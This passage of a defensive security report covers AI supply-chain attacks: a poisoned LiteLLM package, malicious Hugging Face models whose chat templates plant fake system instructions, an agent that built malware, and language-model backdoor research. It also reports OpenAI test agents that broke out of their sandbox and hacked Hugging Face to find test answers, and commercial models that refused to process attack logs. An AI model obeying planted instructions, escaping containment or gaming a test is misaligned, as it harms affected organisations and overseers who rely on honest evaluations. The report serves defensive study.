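Pinning is the easiest of these, but many companies don't do it. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 per cent of LiteLLM installations in March fetched the latest version. Willison reports an analysis by Daniel Hnyk, which found that 88 per cent of the 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM had version requirements that allowed the malicious versions. Companies should also pin container images by hash, because the October attacker replaced the images behind labels such as "latest".

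A waiting period also protects companies that want regular updates. Several installers now support one, including pip, npm and uv. Waiting delays urgent security fixes, so some update tools make an exception for them. It also depends on somebody else finding the malware. In March, a bug made the malware crash the machines it infected, according to Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* (2026). If every user had waited, nobody would have seen the crashes. This is less of a problem if security companies examine new releases themselves, as many do.

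Short-lived credentials would have helped most on LiteLLM's side, because the attack began with a key that still worked four and a half months after it leaked. If the key had expired, or if the GitHub token could only have been used to propose changes to one repository, the attacker would have needed another way in. LiteLLM adopted short-lived tokens for publishing to PyPI after March, but they made no difference in October because the genuine pipeline published the package.

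### Scanners and registry checks

Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* (2026) says its tools blocked the malicious versions released in the March attack within seconds of publication, and Chainguard (2026) says its customers were safe. Both claims are plausible, since a new file that runs hidden code whenever Python starts is an obvious warning sign. But vendors choose which successes to announce, so a buyer also needs to know how many malicious releases a scanner misses and how many harmless ones it blocks.

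Scanners that look for known flaws can miss new malware because it is not yet on any list. LiteLLM's *July Townhall Updates* say that the company checked every proposed code change and scanned every release, but its dependency and image scanners were of this type. The October malware also never appeared in the public source code. Singh found it by comparing the published package with that code, a check that any outsider can make. Google's OSS Rebuild project automates a similar check by rebuilding popular packages from source, and Willison counted 5,028 PyPI packages in its data in July 2025. Scanners also create a risk, because a build system may give them access to its secrets, as LiteLLM's did with Trivy.

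PyPI receives 700 to 800 new projects a day and depends heavily on outside researchers to report malware. Reports from trusted people can now trigger an automatic quarantine. They did so for telnyx in March, 3 hours 42 minutes after the upload, which was slower than for LiteLLM three days earlier. The first report took 1 hour 45 minutes to arrive, and automatic quarantine cannot shorten that wait. Since July 2026, PyPI has also rejected new files for releases more than 14 days old. This protects users who pin an old version without a hash, but would not have stopped a new release like 1.107.0.

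### Recovering from a malicious package

A company that installed the October release should work in roughly this order:

1. Disconnect every machine that may have run it, because the malware contacts the attacker every hour. Keep a copy of the disk as evidence.
2. Find every installed copy, including those on laptops, in build caches and inside container images. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* lists the affected image labels and times.
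3. Stop the background process and delete the added files before running pip. Pip is itself a Python program, so starting it could run the malware again.
4. Revoke and replace every credential the machine could reach, working from a clean machine so that the malware cannot steal the new ones.
5. Rebuild the machine from a trusted image with a clean version of LiteLLM, such as 1.106.2.
6. Check every package, image and model that the company released after the infection, in case the attacker used stolen credentials to alter it.

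Large companies can have a second team start replacing credentials as soon as the machines are offline. The attacker tested stolen Amazon credentials within hours, so there is little time to finish the search first.

As with the malicious PyTorch component, deleting the package does not make stolen credentials safe again or remove other programs that the malware downloaded. In August 2026, the security companies CloudSEK and Hudson Rock said that the March attack had exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations. Some still worked nearly five months after the theft, according to TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data*. The independent researcher Kevin Beaumont tested some of the keys and found them valid, even though the organisation concerned insisted that it had replaced them. Companies should therefore test each old key after revoking it to confirm that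 the service rejects it.

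## Malicious code in model files

A company can check every package it installs and still run an attacker's code by loading a model. Suppose a developer at the bank downloads a language model from Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish models and datasets, to run on the bank's own machines. The download usually contains the weights, settings, a template for conversations and sometimes Python code. A loading program rebuilds the model from these files, some of which can contain instructions as well as numbers.

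### How loading a model can run a program

PyTorch has traditionally saved models in Python's pickle format. A pickle file is a list of steps for rebuilding an object, some of which can call Python functions named in the file. Normal model files use these calls to create arrays of numbers, but a malicious file can use them to run operating-system commands while the model is loading. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a pickle file that connected the victim's machine to an attacker's server. The file had 108 downloads in three days. It was only 10.2 KB, which should have been a warning because even small language models take up hundreds of megabytes.

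Attackers can also supply malicious code more openly, as custom code. A model with a new design may need code that the loading library doesn't have yet, so its publisher can include Python files and point to them in the settings. The popular transformers library runs these files only if the user switches on an option called trust_remote_code. The code then has the same access as the user's own program. Many legitimate models need this option, so developers get used to switching it on.

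Some attackers ask the user to run a script. In May 2026, someone copied the page for OpenAI's Privacy Filter model almost word for word and added a loader that installed password-stealing malware on Windows, according to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). The Hacker News (2026) reports about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes within 18 hours, but the attackers probably inflated both numbers. A high download count is therefore poor evidence that a model is safe and a poor estimate of the number of victims.

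A chat template is a small program that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads. An attacker can try to break out of the template language and run commands on the server, but this fails if the server confines templates to a sandbox. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, explains that a template can also add instructions that never appear in the chat window, which requires no such escape. If a customer asks a bank's model "What is the fee for a transfer?", the template could attach a fake system message ordering the model to run a command. A plain chatbot cannot run it, but an agent with access to a command line might. Pillar Security demonstrated hidden instructions in templates in July 2025, and Düzgün cites a later study that measured the attack on 18 models and four programs for running them.

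An attacker can also hide a whole program behind the weights. This works in GGUF, a format for running compressed models on ordinary computers. A GGUF file begins with a header and a table that lists where each array of weights starts and how long it is. The weights therefore end at

E = D + max(oᵢ + sᵢ)

where D is the start of the data section, and oᵢ and sᵢ are the position of array *i* within that section and its size. Loading programs ignore everything after E, so the model works normally and the hidden program does nothing until a separate command extracts it. A checker can find the extra data by comparing E with the size of the file, and doesn't need to read the weights.

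### What safetensors prevents

The safetensors format stores only numbers and a description of the arrays they form, so the loading program has nothing to execute. The loader also rejects a file if the arrays don't fill it exactly, which prevents anyone from adding a program at the end. But the format covers only the weights, and other files in the model's folder can still contain malicious code.

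| Route | When it takes effect | Does safetensors prevent it? | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle file | During loading | Yes | Refuse pickles, or allow only weights |
| Custom model code | During loading, if the user permits it | No | Keep the option off, or read the code first |
| Separate script | When the user runs it | No | Use a standard loading program |
| Template that attacks the server | When the server processes it | No | A template sandbox |
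| Template that adds instructions | In every conversation, or after a trigger phrase | No | Replace it with a reviewed template |
| Program after the weights | When another command extracts it | Yes | Compare the file's size with E |
| Program within the weights | When another command extracts it | No | Block the command that would extract it |

The last route goes back to EvilModel, a 2021 study that hid malware in the least significant bits of a model's weights. At one bit per weight, an 11.5-megabyte program would need about 92 million weights, or 1 per cent of a nine-billion-weight model. Changing these bits hardly affects the model's answers. Safetensors also cannot prevent backdoors, in which the weights themselves produce harmful behaviour without an ordinary program.

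### Five malicious models among 3.27 million

On 26 November 2026, Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, each of which is one publisher's folder for a model. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 226,310 of them had GGUF files, holding 2.56 petabytes of weights. Düzgün found five malicious repositories, from two accounts, which had been downloaded 2,428 times by the next day. The title of Düzgün's post calls these "2400+ victims", although its text acknowledges that downloads are not people. The number of victims could be far lower, because loading a model was not enough to trigger either attack.

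The larger campaign used a new account called Mir2k. Its owner created 14 repositories on 22 November and left 12 empty, named after models that developers might soon release. The other two offered "uncensored" models, versions without the usual safety restrictions, and had 1,946 of the downloads. Each had a Windows program behind its weights that steals browser passwords, records keystrokes, watches through the webcam and mines cryptocurrency when the computer is idle.

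On 26 November, the attacker replaced both models' harmless templates with ones containing an instruction to begin every answer with a command. A user who pasted that command into PowerShell, the Windows command line, would extract and start the hidden program. People who downloaded the files before the change have the hidden program but not the malicious template.

The attacker's reason for waiting is unknown. A harmless template would pass a check on the day of upload, and the models could collect downloads in the meantime, as the cloned skills on skills.sh did. But the trigger may not have been ready. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), the attacker replaced the templates twice that day. The first version looked for the model in one fixed folder, while the second searched the user's whole profile, which looks like a fix for a design that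 often failed.

The second account, timdedid, published three identical copies of a small model aimed at security specialists. If the user's latest message contained "What is", the template added a fake system instruction to download a script and run it in a hidden window. The attack could work only if the model obeyed and the user had connected it to an agent with permission to run commands. Düzgün could not recover the script, so nobody has established what it did.

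### An agent that leaked its own keys

Two days before the scan, an AI agent had published malicious models on the same site. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises an investigation by the security company JFrog, which concluded with high confidence that an agent called ARTEX built, uploaded and tested the models. The person directing the agent is unknown.

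The first model was disguised as a version of Meta's Llama. It contained no real weights and combined three attack routes: custom code, pickle files and a template that attacked the server. PyTorch's default settings since version 2.6 block these pickles, and the transformers library's sandbox blocks the template. Custom code was the most reliable route, but it needed the user's permission. If any of the routes worked, the malware collected passwords and keys from the machine and uploaded them to the attacker's own repository on Hugging Face. Many companies allow connections to that site, so the uploads could pass for normal traffic.

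Fourteen seconds after the upload, the malware ran on the agent's machine. It published the agent's OpenAI key, database password and task list, which showed that the agent was also running a phishing server. About five hours later, the same account published a second model that contained no weights, and Hugging Face's scanners did not flag it. The site disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day. JFrog found no data stolen from anyone else.

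The case shows that an agent can assemble and publish this kind of malware, but the result was clumsy and used only known techniques. The bigger change may be that new versions take less time and effort to make. If an agent can make one within hours, defenders will have less time to update tools that recognise particular files.

### What the scanners missed

Hugging Face scans uploads for viruses and uses picklescan, an open-source tool that looks for dangerous function calls in pickle files. HiddenLayer, an AI security vendor, notes that Hugging Face also sent all the files from one group of suspicious repositories to VirusTotal, which scans files with many antivirus programs. Attackers have got past these checks in several ways.

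| Date | What the scanners missed | Why |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Two models that gave attackers remote control | The attackers used 7z compression where PyTorch normally uses ZIP |
| March 2026 | The fake Qwen2 model | Some scanners reported "No issue" and others had not yet run |
| November 2026 | The ARTEX agent's second model | It had no pickle file to scan |
| November 2026 | The Mir2k and timdedid models | The harmful parts were in templates and behind the weights |

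PointGuard AI's *Malicious ML Models Discovered on Hugging Face* describes the 2025 case, which the security company ReversingLabs discovered. Picklescan reported an error on the files, but Python could still run the instructions that came before the broken part. The picklescan developers have since fixed this bug, according to GrackerAI's *Malicious ML Models on Hugging Face Exploit Broken Pickle Format*. Similar gaps can appear whenever a scanner and a loader interpret the same file differently.

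The virus scan covers only files under 2 GB, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026). Judging by its name, one of the Mir2k models has nine billion weights, which would take up about 4.5 GB even at four bits per weight. The attacker also put half a megabyte of filler after one hidden program to defeat scanners that read only the end of a file, and compressed the other program so that it had no recognisable signature.

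Outside researchers did better in these cases. HiddenLayer reported the fake Privacy Filter, and JFrog reported the ARTEX models. Düzgün found the five GGUF models with gguf-radar, a free tool that examines templates and hidden data without running anything. As with package scanners, published successes don't include misses or false alarms, so these cases don't establish whether a commercial scanner is better than a free one. A fair comparison would test all the scanners on the same mix of harmless and malicious models.

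### Why a good scanner still raises mostly false alarms

Even a very accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms when malicious models are rare. Suppose a scanner finds all five malicious repositories and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones. Over 3.27 million repositories, that is about 3,270 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is

5 / (5 + 3,270) ≈ 0.15%

or about one in 655. At ten minutes per alarm, checking them all would take one person more than 13 working weeks. For half the alarms to be real, the scanner could wrongly flag only about 1.5 harmless repositories per million.

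Scanning a smaller, riskier group of models produces fewer false alarms. Across the 226,310 GGUF repositories, the same error rate would produce about 226. All five malicious models were labelled uncensored, and Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counts more than 6,500 models with such labels in July. Scanning only those would produce six or seven false alarms alongside the five real ones. Attackers could switch to other labels, so the site would still need to scan everything else.

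False alarms are much less of a burden for a company that downloads models than for Hugging Face. If the bank tries 50 models a year, it can expect one false alarm every 20 years, and it can then choose another model. It should probably set its scanner to be stricter than would be practical for Hugging Face.

Five is also a lower bound, because the scan could count only what gguf-radar detected. The tool looks for harmful templates and hidden data, and isn't designed to find malicious Python code or pickles. The scan also covered a single day, after Hugging Face had already disabled the ARTEX repositories. Less than a month earlier, Antipov (2026) reported in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* that many fake models on the site were mining cryptocurrency for the attackers, and that one of the most popular contained no neural network.

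The bank could avoid much of this problem with a rule about formats, because nobody would have to decide whether a file is malicious. It could accept only safetensors weights, refuse custom code and supply its own template. This would reject many harmless models, but it would have kept out every malicious file described so far, including those the scanners missed.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

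Checking a publisher's account helps little if an intruder can change files on the site itself. In July 2026, intruders used a malicious dataset to enter Hugging Face's internal systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the dataset exploited both a loader that ran custom code and a template in a settings file, which resemble two of the ways a model can attack its user. The code ran on a machine that processes datasets. From there, the intruders collected passwords and keys and moved into several internal groups of servers over a weekend.

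Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI announced that the AI agents behind the intrusion were its own. It had been testing the hacking skills of an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol with some safeguards switched off. The models broke out of their isolated test environment to look for the answers to the test. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* reports that they reached Hugging Face's production database, which contained the answers. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an independent investigation based on public traces, adds that they searched the company's internal Slack messages.

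Hugging Face confirmed unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several service credentials. It found no evidence that anyone had altered public models, datasets or hosted applications, and its own software packages and container images were clean. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* rightly describes such findings as limited, because the intruders could have had the access to alter a package without using it. The agents wanted test answers and had little reason to change models, which gives some further reassurance.

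Someone with a different aim and the right access could have replaced a trusted model under its real publisher's name. A company that had recorded the hash of an earlier download would notice the change, but a new user would have no earlier hash to compare. A signature made with a key that Hugging Face doesn't hold would help both of them detect the replacement.

Hugging Face closed both entry routes, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and advised its users to replace their access tokens. Its staff first tried to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded actions with commercial language models, but these refused to process the attack commands. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on their own servers. Companies that plan to use AI in an investigation should therefore test in advance whether their chosen model will process such commands.

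### Removing a malicious model

Hugging Face disabled all five GGUF repositories within about two days of the scan. Faisal reports that the download count had risen to 2,807 by then, almost 400 more than in Düzgün's post. Disabling a repository stops new downloads but does not remove copies already on users' computers.

It also doesn't affect copies on other sites. On 29 November, KIberblick found one of the timdedid models still available on Ollama, another service for downloading models, where it had been downloaded 173 times. KIberblick identified it without downloading it, by matching its published hash to that of the malicious file. Comparing hashes would miss a copy that someone had compressed differently or changed by a single byte, so sites would need to share descriptions of the harmful template and hidden program as well as hashes of whole files.

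Warning people who have already downloaded a model is harder. A site can contact users who were logged in, but anyone can download a public model without an account. It is unclear whether Hugging Face notified anyone who had downloaded the five models. A company can distribute models to its staff from an internal store that records who received which version, so that it knows whom to warn.

A company that finds one of these files should stop using it. If the hidden program may have run, the clean-up is much the same as for a malicious package. However, KIberblick warns against ending the Mir2k program by hand, because this crashes Windows. If the program never ran, gguf-radar can rebuild the file with the same weights and without the extra data. Downloading the model from its original developer is safer, when possible, because whoever added the data may also have altered the weights.

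Loading an unfamiliar model in isolation limits the damage from anything the checks miss. The bank could open it on a temporary virtual machine that holds no passwords and has no internet connection. If the weights are in a pickle file, the developer can convert them to safetensors there, copy out only the new file, and delete the machine. If a server must download models from Hugging Face, the bank can still block its uploads, which would have stopped the ARTEX malware from sending anything out.

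Isolation works less well against harmful templates, because they take effect when people use the model. A template that caused no visible problems on the test machine could still pass harmful instructions to an agent on the bank's main network, or cause the model to show an employee a harmful command to paste. The bank therefore also has to review the template before release and limit the commands its agents may run.

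## Backdoors in model weights and training data

A model can pass every check on its format, code and template and still have harmful behaviour in its weights. A scanner can read malicious code in a model file because code consists of instructions, but learned behaviour comes from the combined effect of millions or billions of numbers, which nobody can yet read as a list of rules. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) compares a poisoned model to one that has learned the rule "If you see this trigger phrase, perform this malicious activity".

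### What counts as a backdoor

A model backdoor consists of a trigger and a behaviour that the attacker chose. In the notation of *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), f is the model, x is an ordinary prompt and g(x, t) is the same prompt with the trigger t added. The attacker wants

f(x) = a normal answer, but f(g(x, t)) = y*

where y* is the attacker's chosen response. The trigger can be a rare string of characters, a date or a type of task. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report on threats to advanced AI systems, distinguish backdoors from other deliberate changes to a model. The table adds ordinary errors.

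| Problem | Deliberate? | When it appears | How a tester might find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | Yes | Only with the trigger | By finding the trigger or examining the weights |
| Sabotage | Yes | In most tasks | Lower scores on ordinary tests |
| Planted political bias | Yes | Whenever the subject comes up | Repeated questions on the subject |
| Secret loyalty, where a model works for the attacker on its own initiative | Yes | In many situations, without a fixed trigger | Very hard, since the model may hide its aims |
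| Ordinary error | No | Wherever training went wrong | Ordinary quality tests |

Intent can be hard to prove, as with other components. A coding model that writes insecure code only for one obscure library may have learned to do so from bad public examples.

### Two ways in

An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data or changing the weights directly. Developers first train a model on huge amounts of web text (pretraining), then use smaller, mostly private datasets to turn it into an assistant (post-training). Anyone can try to poison the web text, but poisoning the private data usually takes an insider.

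An attacker can change a published model's weights by downloading the model, training it further and publishing the result. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes coding models that put malicious code into every answer when asked to change the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. One person made them on a single graphics processor, taking between 14 minutes and a few hours per model.

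Attackers can also plant a backdoor by editing weights directly, without training the model. In November 2026, Microsoft researchers did this by changing a handful of inactive neurons, according to TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'*. The same month, researchers at Purdue and Stony Brook universities had AI agents do the editing. *AI Agents Plant Hidden Backdoors in Vision Models by Editing Weights Directly* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the agents changed as little as 0.0003 per cent of a model's weights, for under $30 per backdoor. In a model with three billion weights, that would be about 9,000 weights. HAMLOCK also needs only a few altered neurons, but it relies on a malicious circuit to change the model's answer.

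Banerjee and Aarne give direct changes to a model's weights a lower priority because crude ones, such as adding random noise, make the model visibly worse. That reasoning doesn't cover small, targeted edits. A buyer could detect any edit by comparing the weights with the developer's original file, but only if the buyer has a trustworthy copy of that file.

### The 250-document study

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) by training 72 language models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (weights), and the larger ones trained on proportionally more text.

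The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's training data. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then several hundred random tokens (words or parts of words). They wanted the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared, a behaviour that is harmless in a laboratory and easy to measure without post-training.

The researchers tested the models on 300 prompts, with and without the trigger, and measured how unpredictable the resulting text was. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's standard training data and 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's.

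The fixed number makes large models much easier to attack than if an attacker had to poison a set percentage of the training data. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 0.1 per cent of the data would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the same length. One person could plausibly publish 250. However, the researchers put their documents straight into the training data. A real attacker would have to publish more, since crawlers miss some pages and developers filter out others.

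Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in two smaller experiments. In one, the trigger made a partly trained model switch from English to German. In the other, they poisoned the post-training data so that a model would answer harmful requests containing the trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the second attack. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) groups these results with earlier studies in which a few dozen poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor during post-training.

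The study does not show that 250 documents could make a model steal data. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and the researchers did not check whether the pretraining backdoors would survive post-training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) makes the same point and adds that the most advanced models have far more than 13 billion parameters.

### From gibberish to harmful commands

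A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous backdoor, meant to make an AI agent download and run a program from the attacker's website. They trained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1 per cent of it poisoned, then used clean post-training data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer.

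One trigger was a rare string that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on computers at the AI company Anthropic. The table shows the share of requests for which the finished agent gave the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts.

| Trigger | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
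|---|---|---|---|
| File path containing "anthropic" | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| Rare string | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |

The attack counts as successful if the agent gives the command in at least one of 32 attempts, so the reported rate is higher than the success rate for a single attempt. An agent that gave the command in 8 per cent of attempts would score 1 − 0.92³², or about 93 per cent. Hu and colleagues chose this measure because a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success.

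The most effective poison was ordinary prose that stated the rule as a fact, for example in a note about a software update. Fake conversations in which an assistant followed the rule scored only 3.2 per cent with the file-path trigger on the largest model. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests and almost never gave the command without a trigger.

At 0.1 per cent, the poison came to about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times as many as Souly and colleagues needed to produce gibberish in the 2025 study. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents and the rare string, the largest model gave the command for only 1.4 per cent of requests. Complex behaviour therefore seems to need more poison, although nobody has reported how few documents the file-path trigger would need. The experiment also could not test whether the necessary number stays fixed, because all three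 model sizes trained on the same amount of text.

### A backdoor that depends on the processor

Computers store most fractions only approximately, so the order of a calculation can change its result. Bfloat16, the common 16-bit format for model weights, can represent 256 and 258 but not 257. If a processor rounds after every step, (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, while 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. Different processors and their software add numbers in different orders and treat very small numbers differently, so the same model can give slightly different results on two machines. These differences are normally harmless, but an attacker can train a model to respond to them.

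*Weight2Shell* (2026), by the blockchain security company CertiK, demonstrates such an attack. The researchers typed "hello Mr Andersen" into Codex, a coding agent that they had connected to an altered version of Alibaba's Qwen model. The agent opened the Calculator program when the model ran on a Mac, but only replied politely when the model ran on an NVIDIA A100 processor. The weight files on both machines had the same hash, and the model contained no code that checked the device's name.

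The researchers had first looked for a reproducible difference between the A100 and the Mac. They doubled 4,096 tiny numbers, each either 2⁻¹³⁰ or −2⁻¹³⁰. The A100 returned the correct answer every time, while the Mac returned zero every time. Many neurons in a language model multiply two values, one of which acts as a gate. If the gate value is tiny but not zero, the neuron still has some effect when the model runs on the A100, but on the Mac the value becomes zero and the neuron has no effect.

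CertiK first taught the model to request a program, then trained the gate to suppress that request. The suppression disappeared on the Mac. According to The Hacker News' *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware* (2026), the same method could also make a model answer requests it would normally refuse. The attacker must be able to change the weights. The agent could open Calculator only because it had permission to run commands. The demonstration is convincing for this model and these two machines, but it doesn't show how reliably the method works elsewhere.

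In *FloatDoor*, Loose, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) trained a coding model to write insecure programs when run on an NVIDIA A100 processor and safe ones when run on the newer H200. On deliberately difficult tasks, 49.0 per cent of its programs were insecure on the A100 and 15.7 per cent on the H200, compared with 11.8 per cent before they added the harmful behaviour. Using a harmless hidden marker instead of insecure code, they could also distinguish Google, Amazon and NVIDIA processors.

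Calculating with 32-bit numbers, or setting the smallest 10 per cent of the weights to zero, almost completely stopped the marker from working. Loose and colleagues warn that an attacker who expected these defences might get around them, and 32-bit calculation is considerably slower. The bank should therefore test a model on the same type of processor and with the same software that its customers will use. If a cloud company moves the model to another type of processor, the bank needs to test it again.

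### Looking for backdoors

**Filtering the training data.** Developers can make poisoning harder by removing suspicious documents before training. If a filter catches 90 per cent of the poison, an attacker who needs 250 documents to get through has to publish 2,500. But poison written as ordinary prose is hard to recognise. Banerjee and Aarne cite Phantom Transfer, a study in which a language model failed to filter out the poisoned examples even when told exactly how the attack worked. They also cite research on backdoors that a model learns by generalising from other examples, so that the trigger and behaviour never appear in the training data.

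**Testing behaviour.** Testers can try many prompts and look for strange answers, but they rarely find the trigger by chance, as is also true of logic tests of chips. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word sequences, and trying them all at 1,000 a second would take almost 4,000 years. The trading company Jane Street ran a public contest to find the backdoors in three versions of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* lists automated random prompting among the approaches that did not work. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* describes similar failures with prompting, then partial success from analysing the weights.

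Tests that check only the model's answer can also miss an agent's hidden actions. In *SilentCall* (2026), the trigger makes the agent send data to the attacker but doesn't change the reply the user sees. Testers therefore need to record every action the agent takes.

Microsoft has built a scanner that searches language models for backdoor triggers. It relies on the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples used to plant the backdoor. The scanner prompts the model to repeat some of its training data, picks out suspicious phrases and checks whether each one causes unusual attention patterns inside the model or makes its output unusually predictable. Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and reports that it was effective, with few false alarms. The scanner needs the model's weights and works best when the trigger always produces the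 same response, so a backdoor that inserts a different security flaw into each program is harder to detect.

The search is easier if an approximate trigger also works. Microsoft found that part of a trigger was often enough to activate a backdoor, and *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that quite different words could activate the same backdoor. But the language-switching backdoor in Souly and colleagues' study hardly ever responded to similar triggers, so attackers can make some backdoors precise. A search that misses the trigger can still find related phrases. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" first for a model whose trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. None of these phrases activated the backdoor, but they would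 help an investigator decide what to try next.

**Analysing internal activations.** A probe is a small classifier that takes as input a model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes a prompt. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which probes had a more than 99 per cent chance of ranking a random triggered prompt as more suspicious than a random normal one, although their training examples contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. However, the researchers had planted the backdoors themselves. A probe can also detect a backdoor only when the model processes a triggered prompt, so it is better suited to monitoring a model in use than to certifying it beforehand.

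Researchers can also try to locate the backdoor's mechanism inside the model. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models trained to switch languages in response to a trigger, and reports internal features that distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. Some of these features did not control the behaviour, so switching them off would not necessarily disable the backdoor.

### Can a backdoor be undetectable?

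Researchers have proved that, under certain assumptions, some backdoors are impossible to detect. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows how an attacker can add a hidden check for a digital signature to any model. The backdoor works only on inputs the attacker has signed. If the signature scheme is secure, testers who can only send inputs and read outputs therefore have no practical way to find even one input that reveals the backdoor.

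The 2022 proof is more limited when testers can read the weights, because that part covers only specific training algorithms, according to *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024). That paper uses a cryptographic method of disguising programs to extend the result to some language models, but in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa consider such constructions far from practical.

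Bogdanov and colleagues have a simpler construction. Their networks begin with a fixed layer of random numbers that compresses *n* inputs into *m* values. The attacker chooses these numbers so that adding a secret pattern to any input barely changes the output. A photograph and a very different image could then look almost the same to the network. Even with unlimited computing power, a tester who sees every weight can distinguish the altered network from a clean one with an advantage of at most about

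√(m/n)

ignoring logarithmic factors. This is small when the first layer compresses heavily. The proof also requires inputs made of whole numbers and later layers that neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. Finding the secret pattern must also be as hard as certain problems in cryptography. Ordinary language models learn their first layer during training, so the result doesn't apply to them directly. The backdoor also makes inputs look alike and does not produce a chosen command.

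*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker cannot get this kind of protection through poisoned labels alone. If a training procedure can teach a model to recognise a trigger from labelled examples, a defender with as many examples can use the same procedure to learn to recognise it. In Kaneko's experiments on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction.

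This is reassuring only if the defender has labelled examples of the trigger, and defenders usually have none before an attack. The proof also doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights or control the random numbers used in training. The undetectable constructions use these methods, so the two sets of proofs are compatible.

### Is the problem neglected?

Banerjee and Aarne argue that protection against tampering gets less attention than secrecy or reliability. Companies have a strong reason to keep their services running because failures lose them money. The research organisation RAND has published a framework for protecting model weights from theft, but Banerjee and Aarne know of no equivalent for protection against tampering. They want US intelligence agencies to test AI companies' security and private specialists to try to poison advanced models.

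In the paper's main scenario, set in 2028, Chinese agents break into an AI company, learn how its data filters work and publish poisoned code that gets past them. The company's next coding model adds subtle security flaws to American software, and nobody notices for nine months. By then, banks and government agencies have used the model so widely that they have to rewrite years of work.

The scenario is possible, but every step has to succeed. Banerjee and Aarne themselves call pretraining attacks "spray and pray", because attackers cannot control which documents a developer keeps or what the model learns from them. The model must also write different flaws for different programs. Hu and colleagues planted only one fixed command, and they list tailored flaws as an open question. The damage described also seems exaggerated, because companies would still have the versions of their software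 from before the nine months began.

The evidence from outside laboratories is also thin. Banerjee and Aarne give the example of a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who put text in public code repositories that later helped users bypass the safety rules of the DeepSeek R1 model. This suggests that outsiders can influence a model through public data, but it is very different from a secret military or financial attack. Banerjee and Aarne also doubt that criminals would try to backdoor models, because stealing data or demanding a ransom pays better.

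The argument that backdoors are neglected is stronger than the scenario presented with it, although researchers are studying them. Several groups published new attacks and detection methods in 2026, but buyers still have no test that can rule out a backdoor.

### Removing a backdoor

The best remedy depends on how the backdoor got in. If someone altered a model after its release, the owner can replace it with the developer's original file. This takes little effort and removes the backdoor completely if the original is clean. If the poison was in the post-training data, the developer can go back to the model as it was before post-training, clean the data and repeat that stage.

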